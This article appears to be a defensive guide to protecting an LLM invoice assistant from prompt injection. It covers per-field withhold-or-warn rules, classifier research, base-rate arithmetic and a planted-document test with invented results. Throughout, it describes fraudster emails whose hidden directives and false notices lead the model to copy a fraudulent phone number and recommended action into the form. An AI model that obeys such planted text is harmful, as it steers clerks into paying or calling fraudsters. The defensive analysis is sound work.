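A forced pause could also stop working because of the confirmation fatigue that Seip and colleagues warn of. Making the clerk think may help. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite research by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) on "cognitive forcing functions", which require people to engage with a decision before accepting an AI system's advice. These can reduce overreliance, but people may like the system less. In the accounts office, the application could ask the clerk to enter the number they called and compare it with the supplier's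 record. The clerk could then no longer just click through, but one who had already called the fraudster would learn of the mistake only after the conversation, so the question would have to come before the call, while the correct number was on the screen.

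## Which fields need a source label, a warning or a block?

Clerks would soon ignore warnings if every field had one, but without any warnings a clerk would have no reason to doubt the fraudster's telephone number. The developer therefore has to choose a treatment for each field. The application can show a value plainly, with a source label or with a warning, or it can withhold the value until ordinary code has matched it with a trusted record. If it withholds a value, the clerk can still open the original email.

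The two-stage procedure below is a synthesis. Santos-Grueiro requires developers to classify every field before a model fills it in, and OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* calls for human approval of high-risk actions. Both mainly concern what a program does, and the procedure applies similar questions to what a reader does.

### Designing the schema

Before the application reads any email, the developer answers four questions about each field:

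1. Can outside text reach it? Influence counts as well as copying. Nikolić and colleagues treat content on a web page as untrusted if the site's owner cannot vouch for it, even if the owner put it there. By that test, a telephone number in the supplier records is outside text if a member of staff once copied it from an email.
2. Can its type carry an instruction or a contact detail? A sentence can carry both, and a telephone number is a contact detail. A yes or no is neither.
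3. Would a reader act on the value itself? The clerk pays the total and calls the number, but reads the summary to understand the invoice. The same words can need different treatment in different places. Santos-Grueiro's system accepts a line of untrusted text as a comment and rejects it as an approval.
4. Can the reader undo the act? Moving an invoice to another budget takes a minute, but money sent to a fraudster may never come back.

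The answers give each field a default treatment. The developer applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If no outside text can reach the field, show it plainly.
2. If a reader would act on it and could not reliably undo the act, withhold it until it matches a trusted record. If no such record exists, show it with a warning.
3. If it can carry an instruction or a contact detail, show it with a source label.
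4. Otherwise, show it plainly.

The rule about actions a reader cannot undo comes before the rule about field types because even a yes-or-no field can cause serious harm, for example through a false "no" in `bank_details_changed`.

Developers also add fields later. If someone adds `payment_note` next year, the application should withhold it until the developer has answered the four questions.

A default treatment is sometimes a sign that the developer should change the schema instead. Kim and colleagues propose a design review in which a security architect lists what each check establishes and what it leaves open, then places a control where the gap first appears. In their reconstruction of the SolarWinds attack, the gap first appeared at the output of the build process, before the company signed the file. For `contact_phone`, it appears when the model takes a number from an email. Removing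 the field from the schema prevents the model from filling it, whereas an on-screen warning appears only after the model has done so.

### Checking the output

The second stage runs each time the model returns a form. The application first checks the provenance of each value, for example by looking for a supporting quotation in the email. It then searches the text for signs that someone is trying to direct the reader:

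| Finding | What the application does |
|---|---|
| It cannot establish the source | Withholds a value that the clerk would act on, and adds a warning to anything else |
| A telephone number, account number or link that is not in the supplier's record | Removes it from the displayed text and adds a warning |
| A command to the reader, such as "call" or "reply" | Labels the sentence as the sender's request |
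| A claim to speak for an institution, such as a bank or the company's own finance department | Compares the claim with the sender's address, and adds a warning if they disagree |
| Urgency | Nothing by itself, but adds a warning if there is another finding |

Urgency alone is weak evidence because honest suppliers also chase late payments. As an extra precaution, the application should display links as plain text so that nobody clicks on them by accident.

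These findings can make a treatment stricter but never more lenient. The fraudster chooses the wording of the email, so harmless wording is no evidence that `contact_phone` is safe to display.

The summary from the original invoice review reads, "Invoice for October paper deliveries. The supplier's bank details have changed." The content search would find nothing in it, because it contains no command, number, link or urgent language and mentions no institution except the supplier. The summary would keep its default source label, and the clerk's protection would depend on how the application treats the other fields.

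### The eight fields

Outside text can reach every field on the accounts-payable form, because the model reads the email before it writes any of them. The other three questions have different answers:

| Field | Can it carry an instruction or contact detail? | What does the clerk do with it? | Can the clerk undo that? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `supplier_name` | Yes | Opens that supplier's record | Not after paying the wrong supplier | Withhold until it matches a record |
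| `invoice_total` | No | Pays that amount | Only if the supplier refunds the difference | Show plainly if it matches the purchase order, otherwise with a warning |
| `due_date` | No | Schedules the payment | Yes, until the payment goes out | Show plainly |
| `category` | No | Assigns the cost to a budget | Yes | Show plainly |
| `bank_details_changed` | No | Decides whether to verify the account | Not after paying | Show "yes" with a warning, and withhold "no" until code has compared the account numbers |
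| `summary` | Yes | Reads it to understand the invoice | There is no act to undo | Show with a source label |
| `recommended_action` | Yes | Follows it | Often not | Withhold the model's text and show a sentence that the developer wrote |
| `contact_phone` | Yes | Calls it | No | Withhold until it matches the number on record |

The total is an exception to strict withholding. If it differs from the amount on the purchase order, the application can show both amounts and let the clerk compare them.

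In the fraudster's email, the supplier's name, amount, date and category all pass their checks, and the application shows them without a label or warning. It adds a warning to the change of bank details and a source label to the summary, and withholds the recommendation and the telephone number. A genuine invoice from the same supplier would produce no warning, which helps users take the warning seriously when it does appear.

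An invoice from a new supplier has no supplier record to match, so the rules would fill the form with warnings and withheld values. The company should instead send these invoices to whoever verifies new suppliers.

The procedure also works poorly for fields that contain a judgement, such as the score a model gives a job applicant. Hidden text in a CV can influence the score, and a rejected applicant may never get another chance. Because no correct score is on record, the rules would attach a warning to every application, and recruiters would soon stop reading the warnings. It would be more useful to remove hidden text before scoring and have someone read a random sample of CVs without seeing the scores.

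### Fixed rules and classifiers

The treatments in the table are mostly fixed rules. They take almost no computation, a developer can inspect them, and no wording in an email can override them. But they are crude, because every summary gets the same label whether it describes a delivery of paper or a change of bank, and clerks may learn to ignore it.

A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, could flag suspicious summaries based on their content, so that only those carry a warning. Researchers have studied the related problem of identifying which sentences need a citation for years.

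In *Citation Needed*, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) studied Wikipedia's rules in three languages and asked editors to explain their decisions. They identified eight reasons to cite a source, including quotations, statistics and controversial claims, and five reasons not to, such as common knowledge. They then trained a classifier on sentences from featured articles, which editors consider the best. It achieved an F1 score of 90 out of 100, while individual editors scored 77 on the same kind of article because they asked for too many citations.

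The classifier did not transfer to political debates, where it had to find claims that fact-checkers should verify. It tended to label everything as not needing a check. An accounts office could expect similar trouble with a classifier trained on another kind of text.

*CiteWorth* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) tested whether models can detect which sentences need a citation, using 1.2 million sentences from scientific papers in ten fields with the citation marks removed. The best model reached an F1 score of 67 when given whole paragraphs and 62 when given one sentence at a time. Context probably matters for a form too. For example, "Please use the new account" is more alarming when another field shows that the sender's address is unfamiliar.

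More recent work suggests the task is harder than the 2019 score implied. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the Wikimedia Foundation now runs. In tests on ten languages, it classified 67.6% of sentences correctly. Given one sentence that needed a citation and one that did not, it ranked the one that needed a citation higher 75% of the time. The 2019 classifier scored 65% on the English sentences in this test.

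Part of that decline may come from how the researchers chose their examples. In 2019, a sentence counted as not needing a citation only if its whole paragraph had none. Baigutanova and colleagues also used uncited sentences from paragraphs with citations, which are harder to distinguish from cited ones. A developer should likewise test a warning classifier on honest emails that resemble fraud, such as genuine notices of new bank details, because testing it only on ordinary invoices would overstate its accuracy.

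A developer might prefer to ask a large language model which fields look suspicious, since this requires no training. Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*, compared the two approaches in 18 languages:

| Model | Correct in English | Correct on average over 18 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Small Llama model, trained for the task | 89.7% | 70.7% |
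| GPT-5.2, with instructions and a few examples | 82.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions and a few examples | 80.6% | 62.9% |

The small model did better, although newer large models might match it. The small model's accuracy varied greatly between languages and was only 53.5% in Bulgarian, where guessing would have given 50%. A company that receives invoices in several languages should therefore measure its classifier's accuracy in each one.

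Training also requires labelled examples. Quaremba and colleagues used 5,000 sentences for each language, which Wikipedia's editors had in effect already labelled by adding citations. An accounts office would have to label its own emails, of which only a handful might be real attacks.

Large models also differ from people about what needs a source. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (Ando and Harada, 2026), 402 people compared pairs of Wikipedia sentences and chose the one that needed a citation more. Eleven models judged the same pairs and agreed with people 50% to 63% of the time (chance agreement would be 50%). Only one person judged each pair, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between people.

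All eleven models chose sentences containing numbers less often than people did. The difference was small for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but reached 22.6% for Mistral Small. This would be a serious weakness on an invoice, where the telephone number matters most. Ordinary code can find every number without a model.

### Evidence and danger

A citation classifier identifies statements that need evidence because a reader has reason to ask whether they are true. An instruction is dangerous if following it would cause harm, and it may not state a fact at all, so even a perfect citation classifier would not identify which fields are dangerous.

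| Sentence in a summary | Does it need evidence? | Is it dangerous to act on? |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice lists what the buyer owes. | No | No |
| Paper prices rose by 12% this year. | Yes | Hardly |
| Call 555-0142 before paying. | It makes no factual claim | Yes, if the number is the fraudster's |
| The supplier's bank details have changed. | Yes | Yes, if the clerk pays into the new account |

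Redi and colleagues list eight reasons for adding a citation, and none of them covers an instruction. They also found that reporting verbs, such as "say" and "suggest", were among the features most closely associated with a citation, though the association was weak. A copied instruction reaches the form without these verbs, so the classifier has one less sign that the text needs a citation.

A correct citation to the fraudster's email would not make the telephone number safe to call. On Wikipedia, citations solve a different problem, since a reliable source settles whether a claim belongs in the article.

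The two problems also differ in how often they occur. When Quaremba and colleagues checked sentences from randomly chosen English Wikipedia articles, 85 out of 99 needed a citation, so a classifier that flags a sentence there will usually be right. Fraudulent emails are much rarer, so most of the emails that even an accurate classifier flags will be honest.

Fixed rules and classifiers work best together. The rule for each field sets the minimum treatment, and the classifier can only make it stricter. A fraudster could rewrite an email until the classifier accepts it, much as Baigutanova and colleagues warn that bad-faith editors might use their tool to make fake content harder to detect. The application would still withhold the telephone number, because the rule for `contact_phone` does not depend on the email's wording.

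### When a warning is worth showing

A warning helps only if the document is hostile and the warning prevents a loss. Every warning also takes up some of the clerk's time. It is worth showing when

p × L × s > c,

where

- p is the chance that the document contains planted text, given everything the application knows about it
- L is the loss if the clerk obeys
- s is the share of readers who would obey without the warning but do not obey with it
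- c is the cost of the warning in attention.

Suppose the loss is the whole invoice, 4,820, reading a warning costs the company 1.00 in the clerk's time, and the warning stops a quarter of readers. The quarter is a guess, because Li and colleagues measured only what people noticed.

The warning is then worth showing if p is greater than 1 ÷ (4,820 × 0.25), or about 1 in 1,200. If 1 document in 10,000 is hostile, the expected benefit of a warning on every form is only 0.12, so it isn't worth showing.

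A detector can raise p by selecting which forms get the warning. Suppose it catches 95% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million documents:

| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 warnings are right, or about 1 in 106. In general, if h is the share of documents that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

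p = (d × h) ÷ (d × h + f × (1 − h)).

Most of the documents the detector flags are harmless, because 1% of all harmless documents far outnumber the attacks. Catching every hostile document would raise the share of flagged documents that are hostile to only 1 in 101. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 1 in 12.

The true share of hostile documents is unknown and could be much lower. Khodayari and Acharya found a rate of about eight per million on public web pages. At that rate, about one in 1,300 of the same detector's warnings would be correct. The rate for business email may be quite different.

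When 1 warning in 106 is correct, the warning still passes the test, with an expected benefit of about 11. But a clerk who processes a hundred invoices a day would see about one warning a day, and a correct one only about every five months. If months of false alarms reduced the share of readers the warning stops from 25% to below 2.2%, it would fail the test.

### How a record changes the calculation

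The supplier record provides evidence that does not depend on how the email sounds. Suppose that 90% of hostile documents contain a telephone or account number that differs from the record, and that 0.5% of harmless ones do, mostly because the supplier really has changed its details. These rates are also invented. They would give the following results per million documents:

| The warning appears when | Hostile documents | Harmless documents | Chance that it is right | Expected benefit |
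|---|---|---|---|---|
| The application displays any form | 100 | 999,900 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.12 |
| The detector flags the document | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 | 11 |
| A number differs from the record | 90 | 5,000 | 1 in 57 | 21 |
| Both happen | 86 | 50 | 63% | 760 |

With both conditions, most warnings are right and the clerk rarely sees one.

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the detector is no more likely to flag a genuine change of details than any other honest email. A genuine notice also contains new bank details and a request to act, so the detector may well flag it more often. If it flagged 20% of these notices, about 1,000 harmless documents would meet both conditions and about one warning in 13 would be correct, which is still much better than with the detector alone.

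If the application requires both conditions, the warning would miss 14 or 15 of the 100 hostile documents instead of 5. The application can avoid much of the resulting harm by deciding separately whether to replace the telephone number and whether to warn the clerk. It should replace an unrecognised number with the one on record whenever they differ, since this takes almost none of the clerk's attention. It can then interrupt the clerk with a warning only when there is further evidence.

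The mismatch also lets the application write a more specific warning, such as "This email gives a number that is not in our records. Call 555-0187 instead." That might stop more readers from calling the number in the email.

### Testing with planted documents

The developer can test the procedure by planting text in copies of real invoices and recording what appears on the screen. The test set should include visible false notices as well as hidden directives, because the model copies instructions from such notices. It should also contain legitimate documents, including genuine changes of bank details, to measure false alarms.

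For each document, the developer takes these steps:

1. Choose a field and a value to plant in it, such as a telephone number that appears nowhere else.
2. Run the document through the complete application, including the parser and the display.
3. Search every field for the planted value, whether or not the model seems to have obeyed a command.
4. Record which treatment the application gave each field that contained it.
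5. Count a failure if the treatment was weaker than the rules require.

Santos-Grueiro keeps similar counts separate. The model's proposals show how much pressure the attack exerts, and the proposals that the gate lets through show whether the defence works. He also does not count an unreadable answer as a completed task, so a form that crashes on a hostile email would block the attack but fail the task.

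These invented results show why the separation matters. The developer tested 300 hidden directives and 300 visible notices for each of two fields:

| Field | Planted text | Reached the field | Shown plainly | Source label only | Warning | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `contact_phone` | Hidden directive | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| `contact_phone` | Visible notice | 291 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 291 |
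| `summary` | Hidden directive | 9 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| `summary` | Visible notice | 274 | 3 | 61 | 210 | 0 |

The visible notices got the fraudster's number into `contact_phone` 291 times. A test that checks only whether the model obeys injected instructions would miss these cases. The application handled the field correctly every time by withholding the number.

The defence failed on the summary field. It should show a warning when a summary contains an unrecognised number, but 66 such summaries appeared without one. Combining all four rows gives a failure rate of 5.5%, which hides the other field's perfect result and the summary's much worse one.

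### What zero failures means

The 300 visible notices produced no failures for `contact_phone`, but this does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is q and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − q)^n.

The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%. If the true failure rate were higher, 300 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

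In Santos-Grueiro's published results, 400 code-repository tasks produced no unauthorised execution. If the tasks were independent, the same calculation would give an upper bound of about 0.75% on the rate of unauthorised execution.

A test with no failures in 300 trials can easily look stronger than it is. If developers spread the trials over eight fields, each field gets only 37 or 38, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for a single field rises to about 8%. If they write ten attacks and try each with thirty supplier names, the trials are not independent, and in the worst case they count as only ten, with an upper bound of 26%. To show that failures occur less than once in 10,000 attacks, a developer would need about 30,000 independent trials with no failures.

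The bound also covers only the kinds of attack in the test. A fraudster who sees how the form responds can try an attack that the developer did not think of, and no number of successful trials with old attacks rules that out. A change to the model, prompt, parser or schema requires a new test. The test does not show what clerks do after they see a warning.

### OWASP's guidance

OWASP recommends several of the same precautions. Its entry on prompt injection advises developers to give the model as few privileges as possible, require human approval for high-risk actions, separate and mark external content, and test the application by treating the model as an untrusted user. SC Media's account of this advice emphasises explicit confirmation before the model triggers anything irreversible, which is close to asking whether a reader can undo the action.

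Human approval is a weaker safeguard on the original form, because the fraudster supplied the information the clerk would use to decide. The procedure therefore checks the telephone number first.

The marks that OWASP recommends for external content are meant for the model. They do not automatically appear in the output, so the application has to add a source label for the clerk.

OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists five key impacts of prompt injection: bypassed safety controls, stolen data, leaked system prompts, unauthorised actions through tools, and manipulation that persists across sessions. None of these fits well when the harm comes from a person following a false recommendation. A developer using only this list could conclude that the accounts-payable assistant, which has no tools and reveals no secrets, was at little risk.

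*OWASP Top 10 for LLM App*, dev-angelist's notes on OWASP's list of ten major risks, includes checking output against predefined formats among its measures against prompt injection. The fraudster's answer would pass this check. Kim and colleagues cite a similar caution from NIST, the American standards agency, that input can be syntactically valid and still malicious. OWASP's list has a separate entry on improper output handling, which mainly concerns output that another program might run, such as code in a web page. An application needs that protection too, but it would not catch "Call 555-0142", because a browser does not run that text as code.

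OWASP's *2. Input threats*, part of its AI Exchange, lists forged structured messages between agents as a separate threat. Forging such a message resembles planting a value in a form, except that the recipient is another program. The same page recommends logging each request's input, output, time and user so that a company can reconstruct an incident. The accounts office's log should also record which treatment each field received and whether the clerk opened the original email. With these records, the company could find every form on which 555-0142 appeared and contact the clerks who saw it.
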